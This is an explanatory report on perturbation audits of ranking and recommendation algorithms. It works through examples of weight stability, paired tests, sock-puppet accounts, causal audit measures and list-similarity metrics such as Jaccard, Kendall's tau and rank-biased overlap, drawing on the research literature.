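# Auditing ranking and recommendation algorithms by changing their inputs

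## What a perturbation audit is

A perturbation audit tests ranking software by changing one part of its input, keeping the rest the same, and measuring how much the resulting list changes. The software may be a search engine, a social media feed, a tool that sorts job applicants or the formula behind a university league table. The change may be as small as one deleted click or a different name on a résumé. Academics, journalists and some of the companies that run these systems have used such tests to find out what a list depends on and whether it serves some groups worse than others.

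### From inputs to an ordered list

A ranking system puts items or people in order, usually by scoring each one and sorting. The simplest score is a weighted sum. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a personnel department with five candidates, each with marks for aptitude and experience. The department multiplies each mark by a weight, adds the two results and sorts the candidates by total. The table shows the five candidates under equal weights, and then with a tenth of the total weight moved from aptitude to experience.

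| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience | Score and rank at 50/50 | Score and rank at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.670 (5th) | 0.678 (5th) |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.740 (1st) | 0.722 (1st) |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.680 (3rd) | 0.700 (3rd) |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.690 (2nd) | 0.688 (4th) |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.675 (4th) | 0.704 (2nd) |

Candidates 4 and 5 have traded places, although nothing about any candidate has changed. If the department interviews two people, a different person gets the second interview. Changing the weights was a perturbation, which is a deliberate, recorded change to one input of a system that lets the auditor see how the output responds. Inputs here include weights and training data as well as whatever a user types or clicks.

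A recommender system is a ranking system whose order depends on the user. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe the basic version in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. A model predicts a score for each user-item pair, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring item they have not yet seen, or picks at random from the top few. The predictions come from the recorded behaviour of all users, so one person's clicks can change what another person sees.

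*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a live ranking system through the code that X has published. When a user opens the main feed, the system collects about 1,700 posts. For each post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it, and the score is again a weighted sum. Multipliers then adjust the score. At the code's default settings, the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow is multiplied by 0.5625. Platforms set much of their policy through numbers like these. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recounts that Facebook once weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like, then reversed this after critics blamed the rule for spreading misinformation and violent content.

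Order matters because users often see only the first K entries of a ranking, called the top-K list, and pay the most attention to those at the top. Exposure is the expected attention a position receives. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) derives it from the share of users who examine each position. A common approximation is 1/log₂(1 + position), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.36 for sixth.

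Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, apply this to six job applicants: three men whom 80, 79 and 78 per cent of employers would find relevant, and three women at 77, 76 and 75. Sort by relevance and the men take the first three places. Their average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, which is 45 per cent less exposure for an average difference in relevance of three points. (Singh and Joachims write 30 per cent, which roughly matches the gap between the two averages, not the women's shortfall relative to the men.)

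Long before the web, American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one. According to *Auditing Algorithms* by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), the company then chose display criteria that put its own flights first.

### Watching a list and changing it

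*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. In many audits, the auditor only collects what a system shows people and measures something about it, such as how varied the items are or how many women appear in the top ten. Sharma and colleagues class most existing measures for recommender systems as observational in this sense. Even accurate measurements of this kind may not show what produced the list.

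*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A tally of clicks counts that visit to the hat's page as caused by the recommender. But someone buying winter gloves may well want a hat too, and might have searched for one a minute later and landed on the same page. The tally can't distinguish a visit the recommender caused from one that would have happened anyway. Tallies of this kind had attributed roughly 10 to 30 per cent of site activity and revenue to recommenders, and the true figure is probably lower, possibly much lower.

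The same difficulty arises with partisan video, where more is at stake. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that what people watch on YouTube reflects both their own preferences and the platform's design, which influence each other. A viewing log records only the combined result, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

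A perturbation audit gets around this by making its own comparison. The auditor obtains the lists that a system *A* returns for an input *x* and for *x′*, the same input with one thing changed, then measures the distance between *A(x)* and *A(x′)*. If nothing else differed, the change caused the distance. Sharma and colleagues break the design into three choices: what to change, which outcome to watch, and what number should summarise that outcome. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Leqi and colleagues frame the same idea as asking how the recommendations would differ if users had behaved differently, or if the training data had been different.

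Most of the work in a perturbation audit is making sure that nothing besides the changed input explains the difference between *A(x)* and *A(x′)*. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that two YouTube accounts with the same profile and viewing history would still not receive identical recommendations. An auditor has to know the size of this repeat-run noise, the change in output between two runs with the same input, before interpreting the distance between *A(x)* and *A(x′)*. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) also argues that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice on a system that takes earlier actions into account. Auditors therefore usually run the changed and unchanged versions side by side.

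An audit can also miss an effect that is there. To guard against this, an auditor can insert a planted control, a disparity of known size, and check that the audit detects it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which 21 workshop participants examined search results that included a deliberately manipulated ranking. The participants had come to trust the more capable of two ranking models, and they missed manipulations.

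### Five things an auditor can change

What an auditor can perturb depends mostly on access, and the access needed varies a great deal.

1. Scoring weights. The auditor needs the formula and the attribute values of every item. Where a league table publishes both, any reader with a spreadsheet can do what the table above does. On X an outsider cannot: Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the released code, all with a default of 0.0, while the values that X actually uses stay outside the release.

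2. Links in a graph. Some systems rank things by their connections. PageRank, the best-known method, scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Kang, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *AURORA*, search for the links or pages whose removal would change the scores most. Since every score depends on the whole network, the auditor needs the complete graph.

3. Training records. The auditor deletes, adds or replaces a record, trains the model again and compares the two sets of lists. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, did this with single records and saw users' lists change substantially while the models' accuracy hardly moved. It takes the training data and the means to retrain, which in practice means an insider, or a researcher with a public dataset and their own copy of the model.

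4. A personal attribute. The auditor submits two inputs that are identical except for one trait, such as the sex or ethnicity that a name suggests. This is a paired test. The trait is normally a protected attribute, one on which the law or a stated norm forbids unequal treatment. Rezk and colleagues describe a study by Wilson and Caliskan that changed only the names on CVs and then ranked the CVs against a job description. Black-box access is enough, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the code, weights or training data.

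5. A user's behaviour. The auditor sets up test accounts, automated accounts with scripted histories (also called sock puppets), and varies what they watch or click. Black-box access is again enough, but the accounts have to build up a history and pass for people. *The Wall Street Journal* ran hundreds of them on TikTok in 2021, and one that lingered on sad videos had a feed full of depressing material in under half an hour. AlgorithmWatch reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such "rabbit hole".

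Companies have by far the most access to their own systems, so they can run experiments that outsiders can't. For example, Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users in 2021. It showed that the timeline algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries that AlgorithmWatch lists, the exception being Germany. But few platforms are credible enough for people to take such results seriously, as AlgorithmWatch observes. Independent auditors can also work with a developer's cooperation, which Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* calls a second-party audit.

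An auditor without the platform's cooperation usually works in the way that *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes, by writing code that sends the platform requests as an ordinary user would, then collecting and analysing the answers. This works only on systems already in use. Bekavac and Mayer add that black-box methods can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. Source code would help explain the behaviour, but outsiders seldom get it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code, and it did not concern a recommender system. X's release includes much of the code but neither the trained models nor the live settings.

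Some perturbations take much less work with access to the model itself. Sharma and colleagues compute their measures either with gradients, which require access to the model's internals, or with black-box queries alone. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a score changes when an input changes slightly.

### Sensitivity and bias

Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given change in the input. Low sensitivity is called stability. Bias is a systematic difference, without an accepted justification, in how groups are treated or what they receive. Sensitivity and bias can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both can make a list look wrong.

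Candidates 3 and 5 in the table score 0.680 and 0.675 under equal weights, and a slight change in the weights reverses their order. Asudeh and colleagues regard items this close as effectively tied when a small change in their scores reorders them, and the same reading seems fair here. The order is sensitive, but it is not biased if such reversals affect all groups alike.

Suppose an employer's software ranks every applicant with a year's gap in employment below every applicant without one. The ranking is very stable, because slightly changing the other weights or swapping the name on a CV never moves an applicant with a gap above one without. It also keeps parents who took time out for children, most of them women, at the bottom, which is bias unless the employer can justify the rule. The gap is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Lawyers would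 call the result disparate impact, a neutral rule that harms one group more, as opposed to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of the attribute itself.

*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) describes software that summarises a ranking in the style of a food label, with separate panels for stability and fairness. The stability panel measures how close together the scores are. The fairness panel tests, among other things, whether a group's share of the top places matches its share of the whole ranking. So an auditor who changes a name and sees the ranking change has shown that it is sensitive to the name, but needs a further argument to call that bias.

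### Two separate origins

The word "audit" here comes from social science, not accounting. Economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. (Lecture slides from Penn HCI begin the history earlier, with the oversight that the UK Parliament ordered for its anti-discrimination law in the 1960s.) Some studies sent trained testers in person. Others, called correspondence audits, sent matched letters or job applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment with employers is a famous example. Letters and applications have an advantage over human testers because two people always differ in more than race or sex.

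Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to online platforms and set out five designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping pages with repeated queries, running sock puppets, and recruiting people online to act as testers. They doubted that reading code would reveal much, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate, and harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what part of Reddit's published ranking code did, and people investigating it had begun feeding it data and examining the output. Causes are hard to infer from surveys and scraping because researchers using them don't manipulate or randomise anything.

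That left the two designs closest to the old field tests. Sandvig and colleagues preferred paid human testers to sock puppets, largely because they feared that automated accounts would break US computer-fraud law. They also noted that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine examines one company, which can be expected to fight back. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), which Sandvig co-wrote, later surveyed the field that grew from this work.

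The other origin of perturbation audits is research on how stable rankings are and how to explain them, which has little to do with discrimination. Asudeh and colleagues asked whether a published ranking would stay the same under slightly different weights, partly because a ranking that only a few weightings can produce may have been cherry-picked. In the same year, Kang and colleagues tried to explain why PageRank puts a given page at the top. *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* (2020) argued that such methods identified the influential links without explaining how they influenced the ranking, and offered visual tools to show this. Oh and colleagues extended this work to recommender systems. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) loosens Asudeh and colleagues' test so that a ranking can count as robust if nearby weights give similar, though not necessarily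 identical, lists.

Sharma and colleagues consider both stability and how much control people have over what they see. In their framework, the auditor measures what happens to a user's recommendations when either that user or other users change their ratings.

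## Specifying the change and measuring how far a list moves

Two auditors can examine the same system and disagree about whether its lists moved much because they changed the input or measured the result differently. An auditor therefore has to specify the intervention, the outcome, and the function that turns the outcome into a number, which are the three choices Sharma and colleagues identify.

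### Naming the change, the outcome and the number

When an audit deletes an input, the system usually needs something in its place. *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?* (2026) compares two replacements in recommenders that draw on a user's past searches: a mask, which is a neutral placeholder, and a real search with similar measured properties. The two lead to different estimates of how much the original search contributed to the ranking. A similar search may preserve the category the user was looking in, which the model can still use, and a placeholder that the model has rarely received as input may itself disrupt the scoring. The mask shows what happens when search content is removed, while the matched search shows whether the original helps more than a similar one would. If an audit reports only that "we removed the search", readers can't tell which of these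 it tested.

The outcome is usually the user's own list. Sharma and colleagues also describe audits that change the recommendations and measure how people rate them, or that change other people's ratings and measure the effect on one user.

How far a list appears to move depends on what counts as a big change. Akpinar and colleagues call this choice subjective: swapping a husky video for one of a similar breed may hardly matter, while swapping it for a political video would. Standard list measures treat both swaps the same. It also depends on how the auditor combines results across users and possible changes. Some measures take the extreme case. Reachability, for example, is the highest probability of seeing a given item that a user could achieve by changing their ratings. Other measures take an average, which can mislead. Sharma and colleagues measured how far one user's ratings could shift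 another user's recommendations in a common type of model, and most pairs of users scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the average would describe almost none of them.

### Observing, intervening and rewinding

Causal researchers use the word "do" to distinguish setting an input from observing it. P(dog videos | likes) is the probability that a feed shows dog videos to people who happen to have liked them, while P(dog videos | do(likes)) is the probability when an auditor makes an account like them, whatever the account would otherwise have done. The two can differ because people who like dog videos also differ from other people in what else they watch, and the recommender may use that too.

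In the causal model behind this notation, a rule determines each variable from the variables that feed into it and some background factors. Applying "do" to a variable replaces its rule with the chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged. Sharma and colleagues use this framework to sort audit measures into three kinds, following a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed.

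Associational measures, such as the variety of items in a feed, are observational. Akpinar and colleagues imagine an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. That user's feed will score as narrow, and so will the feed of someone whose options a bad algorithm has limited.

Interventional measures use the "do" operator, which represents setting a variable to a chosen value. If a user who has always watched cat videos starts watching dog videos and the feed still shows only cat videos, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the user lacks agency over their recommendations.

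Counterfactual measures estimate what would have happened in a past case if an input had been different. Suppose a user sees only cat videos today. If the feed would have been broader had they rated cat videos badly in the past, the narrowness came from the user's own behaviour, and Sharma and colleagues see no violation. To test this, the auditor keeps what can be inferred from the record about the background factors, changes the past ratings and recomputes today's list.

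Nobody can return a live platform to an earlier state and rerun it, so outsiders mostly have to settle for intervening on accounts they control. Sharma and colleagues say that counterfactual quantities are hard, if not impossible, to obtain in practice. Akpinar and colleagues are more optimistic, because an auditor who can feed an algorithm new training data can simulate the counterfactual. That works for a researcher's own copy of a model, but the retraining has to reuse the same random numbers so that only the training data changes.

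### Four ways to compare two lists

Suppose a system returns A B C D E before a perturbation and B A C E D after it. The top two items have swapped places, and so have the bottom two.

Jaccard similarity at K measures how many items two top-K lists share:

Jaccard at K = (items in both top-K lists) ÷ (items in either top-K list)

At K = 3 both lists contain A, B and C, so the score is 1. At K = 4 they share A, B and C but not D or E, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Jaccard ignores the order within the top K and everything below it.

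Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

Five items make ten pairs. Eight keep their order and two reverse, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order. A swap at the bottom lowers τ as much as the same swap at the top, and both lists must contain the same items. If the new list were A B C D F, τ would be undefined for the full lists, and computing it on the four shared items would give 1 even though E had dropped out.

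Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some items, with more weight on the top. At each depth d, the agreement a(d) is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common. RBO is a weighted sum of these agreements:

RBO = (1 − p) × [a(1) + p·a(2) + p²·a(3) + …]

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall, and a small p concentrates them at the top of the list. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) derived a p of about 0.9 from the rates at which people click on search results. With p = 0.9, the agreements in the example (0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1) give 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.547 + 0.656) = 0.29.

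That score looks very low for two lists of the same five items because the formula assumes infinitely long lists. Even identical lists of k items reach only 1 − pᵏ, which is 0.41 for five items. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, divide by this maximum, which raises the example's score to 0.71. Another correction assumes that the agreement at the last visible rank continues forever, which gives 0.88. Researchers typically report this extrapolated version, according to Corsi and Urbano (2024) in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. With p = 0.9, the same pair of lists can therefore have an RBO of 0.29, 0.71 or 0.88, depending on the version used.

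Tied scores can make two lists look more alike than they are, because software often breaks ties by document number, which puts tied items in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 72 per cent of the rankings that research groups submitted to a web-search competition between 2009 and 2014.

Exposure change measures what happens to each item, not to the list as a whole:

exposure change = 1/log₂(1 + new rank) − 1/log₂(1 + old rank)

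A falls from 1 to 0.63 and B rises from 0.63 to 1, while D loses only 0.04. An auditor can add up the changes for a group, such as all the women in a list of job applicants. Swaps within a group cancel out, so if A and B are both women, their swap doesn't change the total. The formula also assumes that attention falls with rank in the same way for every list and every user.

The table gives the scores for the example, then for each swap on its own.

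| Measure | Both swaps (B A C E D) | Top swap only (B A C D E) | Bottom swap only (A B C E D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard at K = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard at K = 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RBO (p = 0.9, divided by its maximum) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Largest loss of exposure | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Which single swap moved the list further depends on the measure. It is the bottom swap by Jaccard at K = 4 and the top swap by RBO and exposure, while tau rates the two equally. An auditor who wanted to call this system perfectly stable could report Jaccard at K = 3, and a critic could dispute that by reporting it at K = 4.

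The choice of measure should depend on how people use the list. If an employer interviews the first four candidates, D loses an interview in the bottom swap, and Jaccard at K = 4 is the only measure in the table on which this change looks serious. In a social media feed, where the first post gets the most attention, the top swap probably matters more. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results on the Israel-Palestine conflict, reports a distance based on RBO together with counts of unshared links and an edit distance, so readers can check whether the finding depends on the measure.

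### Why accuracy scores miss the movement

Developers usually test a recommender by hiding, for each user, an item the user went on to choose and checking where the system ranks it. Recall at K is the share of users for whom the hidden item ranks in the top K. Mean reciprocal rank is the average across users of one divided by the hidden item's rank. If C is the hidden item in the example, it ranks third before and after, so both scores stay the same even though the other four items move.

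Retraining a real model can change its recommendations substantially while barely affecting its accuracy. Betello and colleagues trained two recommender models twice on each of four datasets, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting values. Accuracy usually changed by less than 1 per cent, but the Jaccard similarity of the top-20 lists ranged from 0.08 to 0.57. The lowest similarity came from GRU4Rec trained on New York check-ins, where the two lists shared only about three places out of 20, although no accuracy score changed by more than 0.6 per cent.

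*From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that recommends molecules to test against proteins. On average, two training runs with different seeds shared 2.2 of their top ten molecules from a catalogue of 468. Breaking ties differently within one trained model left 9.94 of ten in common, so ties explain almost none of the movement. On a smaller panel with known results, no seed was clearly better at finding molecules that worked. Many different lists can be about equally accurate, so an accuracy score can't show which one a user got.

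### Subtracting the noise

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its recommendations even when the data stay the same, so a training audit that deletes a record and finds a Jaccard similarity of 0.08 may have detected only the model's ordinary instability. When Betello and colleagues deleted ten check-ins from the start of every user's history in the New York data, GRU4Rec scored a similarity of 0.075, against 0.083 for a new seed alone, so the result reveals very little about the effect of the deletion. Their other model, trained on film ratings, scored 0.57 with a new seed and 0.11 after losing the last ten ratings of every user, which is far more movement than the seed produced.

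Live systems can be just as noisy. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put the same questions up to ten times to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and compared the sources cited in the answers. For answers given within 24 hours, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the topic. For answers from consecutive days it was 0.34 to 0.42, so waiting a day made hardly any difference. An auditor who reworded a question, asked it once and got a similarity of 0.35 would have no evidence that the wording mattered.

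Schulte and colleagues also found lower RBO scores, and infer that the order of the sources changes as well as the selection. The order may change, but some of the gap between their Jaccard and RBO figures must arise because they used the uncorrected version of RBO, in which two identical lists of five sources would score only 0.41.

Audits usually measure noise by running one condition twice. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), each experiment includes a control account set up identically to another account, and both send the same searches at the same moment. Any difference between their results is noise. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) used the same kind of matched accounts on Amazon. When results were in the site's "featured" order, the matched accounts' lists had a Jaccard similarity below 0.8, and the audit treated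 its findings on personalisation under that setting as inconclusive.

A single pair of twins gives only a rough idea of the noise, because the noise varies too. It is better to collect many distances between unchanged runs, collect as many between changed and unchanged runs, and test whether the second set is larger. (Paired yes-or-no decisions, such as interview offers, have significance tests of their own.)

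### What random lists score

A similarity score also needs a baseline, the score two unrelated lists would get. Two lists of ten items drawn at random from a pool of 20 share five items on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about a third, while two drawn from a pool of 5,000 share almost none. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) calculates this baseline separately for each question it puts to four AI search engines, using all the web addresses the four returned as the pool.

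The floor for RBO depends heavily on p. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making recommenders more stable, gives the recommended value as 0.9. At that value, unrelated lists from a large catalogue score close to zero.

Two random orderings of the same N items have an expected RBO of about 10/N when p = 0.9. Each of the first d items in one list has a d/N chance of being among the first d in the other, so the expected agreement at depth d is d/N. RBO averages these agreements with weights whose mean depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here. The expected score is about 0.01 for the 1,000 songs in one of the datasets in *FINEST* and 0.002 for the 5,597 places in another.

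If every depth counts equally, the floor is much higher. The agreement between two complete random lists climbs steadily with depth from almost 0 to 1, so its plain average is about one half. At least one public Python implementation of RBO returns this plain average unless the user sets p. Oh and colleagues don't include p in the settings they list with the code for their 2022 experiments, so a reader can't tell from those settings which floor applies.

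The scores in *FINEST* look more like a flat average than like RBO with p = 0.9. For one model on the dataset of 5,597 places, deleting a few training records left an average RBO of 0.646 and an average Jaccard similarity at K = 10 of 0.114, which means the lists shared about two of their first ten items. With p = 0.9, two shared items can contribute at most about 0.37 to RBO through the first ten depths, and only if they fill the first two ranks in both lists. The other 0.27 or so would have to come from greater depths, which can contribute at most 0.35 in total. The lists would then have to agree on more than three-quarters of their items soon after the first ten, which is hard to believe.

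If p really was 0.9, a score of 0.646 is almost two-thirds of the way from random to identical lists. If the score was instead a flat average across depths, it is less than a third of the way. A flat average would also remove the main reason for using RBO, because the first ten of 5,597 depths would contribute less than 0.2 per cent of the score.

The finding that small edits to the training data change lists a lot holds either way, since the Jaccard scores don't depend on p. But readers shouldn't compare these RBO scores with those from other studies. Betello and colleagues cut their lists at 20 items, so random lists would score near zero whatever p they used, and a score of 0.5 in their study means substantial agreement. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes a similar problem with fairness measures, which researchers often use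 without knowing what kind of list would get the best or worst score. For RBO, an auditor can prevent confusion by running the same code on two shuffled lists and on two identical ones, then publishing both scores along with p and the list length.

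## Changing the weights of a scoring formula or the links of a graph

A ranking based on a weighted sum is the easiest kind to audit. The same inputs always give the same order, so auditors don't have to subtract random variation between runs. Rankings based on links share this advantage. It is still hard to decide which changes to try and to interpret a change in the order.

### How many weightings give the same order

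Take three items with two marks each. A has 0.9 and 0.5, B has 0.6 and 0.9, and C has 0.7 and 0.7. If the first mark gets a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second gets 1 − w, the scores are:

A = 0.5 + 0.4w

B = 0.9 − 0.3w

C = 0.7

At w = 0.6, A, B and C score 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70, so the published order is A B C. As w increases, A passes C at w = 0.5 and B at w = 0.571, and B falls below C at w = 0.667.

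| Range of w | Order | Share of the range of w | Share of angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | B C A | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.571 | B A C | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.571 to 0.667 | A B C | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| 0.667 to 1 | A C B | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Asudeh and colleagues define the stability of a ranking as the share of all possible weightings that produce it. They measure that share by angle, as in the last column. Doubling both weights doubles every score without changing the order, so only the ratio between the weights matters. That ratio sets the direction of an arrow from the origin to the point whose coordinates are the two weights. The arrow can turn through 90 degrees, and the ranking A B C holds for 10.3 of them. The two columns differ because equal steps in w don't turn the arrow by equal amounts. An audit has to say which column it uses, since neither is more correct.

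Someone who wanted the ranking A B C would have had to pick w from a narrow range. But a w picked at random would also fall in that range about one time in ten. Low stability is therefore a reason to ask how the publisher chose the weights, but it doesn't prove that they were rigged.

The stability figure also depends on which weightings the auditor allows. Asudeh and colleagues imagine a personnel officer who thinks aptitude should count about twice as much as experience, give or take 20 per cent. If the same rule applied to A, B and C, the ratio of the weights could run from 1.6 to 2.4. The ranking is A B C up to a ratio of 2 and A C B above it, with A first in both, so the stability of A B C rises from 11 per cent to 58 per cent.

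With three or more attributes, regions on the surface of a sphere replace angles. Asudeh and colleagues estimate the size of each region by drawing random weightings and counting how often each order appears. An order with a stability of one in a thousand takes a thousand draws, on average, to appear.

### Why long lists look unstable

The more items a list has, the more pairs can swap. With two attributes, n items can have at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 different orders as the weights vary, which gives 4 orders for three items, 11 for five and 4,951 for a hundred. The five job candidates whose scores appear near the start of this report reach the maximum of 11. Their order under equal weights holds while the weight on aptitude lies between 0.455 and 0.524, a stability of 8.8 per cent by angle. The average for 11 orders is 9.1 per cent, so this ranking is about as stable as a typical one for those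 candidates.

Asudeh and colleagues ranked diamonds from an online retailer on two attributes and found that stability fell from around one in a hundred with 100 diamonds to below one in a million with 100,000. Low stability for a long list therefore means little until the auditor compares it with the average for that list.

They make this comparison for CSMetrics, a website that ranks computer science institutions by the citations they have received and the citations they can expect. Its score raises these two numbers to the powers α and 1 − α and multiplies the results, so the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum. As α varies, the top 100 institutions can appear in 336 different orders, with an average stability of 0.30 per cent. The default, α = 0.3, gives an order with a stability of 0.32 per cent, the 108th most stable.

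The most stable order covers 2 per cent of the possibilities and occurs at α = 0.608. Cornell then moves from 11th place to 10th, displacing the University of Toronto. Northeastern University climbs from 40th to 35th, which Asudeh and colleagues describe as one of the bigger changes. So doubling the weight on past citations changes the list only mildly. The order is unstable by their definition because any single swap counts as a new ranking, even one between the 99th and 100th institutions. A reader choosing a university would probably call the same list robust. The higher stability of α = 0.608 also doesn't make it a better choice, because how much past citations should count is a judgement about merit, which stability doesn't measure.

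The paper's best-known target is FIFA's ranking of national football teams before the 2018 World Cup. FIFA scored each team on its performance over four years, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starting with the most recent year. Asudeh and colleagues considered only weightings within 1.8 degrees of these and found that the published order of the top 100 teams was not among the 100 most stable orders. Mexico ranked below Tunisia in the published order but above it in the most stable one. The researchers conclude that FIFA should not have relied on such an unstable ranking to seed its tournaments.

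That conclusion seems too strong. A complete order of 100 teams is almost certain to change somewhere when four weights vary, but most swaps would not affect the seeding. A better test would measure how often a team moves from one seeding group to another. Asudeh and colleagues' sampling method is suited to this because it can count top-K lists instead of complete orders. In their experiments, the membership of the top ten was more stable than its exact order. Similarly, in the three-item example, A ranks first over 43 per cent of the range of w, but the full order A B C holds over only 9.5 per cent.

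### Changing an item's marks instead

A weighted sum depends on the items' data as well as the weights. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) keeps the formula fixed and changes one item's data. The auditor first decides how large an error or fluctuation in each attribute is reasonable, and how many places, k, an item may move before the move matters. Local stability is the share of those reasonable changes that are safe. A change is safe if no change of the same size or smaller, in either direction, moves the item more than k places. The method needs only black-box access, so it also works on a learned model whose formula nobody can write down.

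Campbell and Moskovitch tried this on CSRankings, which orders computer science departments by their publications in four areas. They let a department's count, which splits the credit for each paper among its authors, vary by about four papers in artificial intelligence and one in each other area. No such change moved Carnegie Mellon from first place or the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from second. Georgia Tech, in fifth, would drop to eighth if it lost one paper in systems research. The departments ranked fifth to eighth score between 11.13 and 11.58, so a student with offers from all four has little reason to care which ranks highest.

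The method exposed a fault in a model that ranked basketball players. Campbell and Moskovitch had trained the model to reproduce a sports website's list of the top 100 players from their season totals. The model placed Joel Embiid in its top ten, but very small changes to his totals moved him out of it. Embiid had missed much of the season and played only 39 games, so his totals resembled those of much lower-ranked players. The model had apparently memorised his position, and its accuracy on the published list would have hidden this.

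A ranking can be stable under new weights but unstable under new data, or the reverse. Campbell and Moskovitch built a list of ten items in which each beats the next by one point on every attribute. Only a negative weight could reorder them, so the list is perfectly stable in Asudeh and colleagues' sense. But its items had local stabilities of at most 0.08, because a modest change in an item's marks moves it past its neighbours. Another artificial list, made of separated clusters of similar items, had a stability of only 0.03 under new weights, but its items had an average local stability of 0.45 when moves within a cluster were ignored. An auditor needs to measure stability under new weights if they suspect the publisher of choosing convenient weights, and local stability if they suspect the data is noisy.

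### Which attribute a position depends on

An attribute's importance in a ranking cannot be read directly from its weight in the scoring formula. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with eight college applicants, scored 40 per cent on school grades, 40 per cent on a standardised test and 20 per cent on an essay. Ranking the applicants on the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order as the full formula, although the essay has the lowest weight.

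The reason is visible in the marks. For six of the eight applicants, grades and test score add up to exactly 9, so the two heavily weighted attributes cancel out and the essay decides the order among the six. (The example is a little weaker than it looks. Four applicants tie for fourth place on the essay, and the one who completes the top four is the first of them alphabetically.)

Randomizing an attribute is a more direct way to find out what it does. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) develops a family of measures that do this for automated decisions in general. The auditor replaces one of an item's values with values drawn at random from the population and records how much the outcome changes on average. In the three-item example at w = 0.6, replacing A's first mark with B's or C's drops A to third place, while replacing its second mark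 leaves it first, so A ranks first because of its first mark.

However, scrambling one attribute at a time can miss influence. Suppose an applicant has excellent marks in two tests, and either mark would be enough for a place in the top ten. Scrambling one mark changes nothing because the other still secures the place. Both tests would appear to have no influence, although the applicant would not make the top ten without them.

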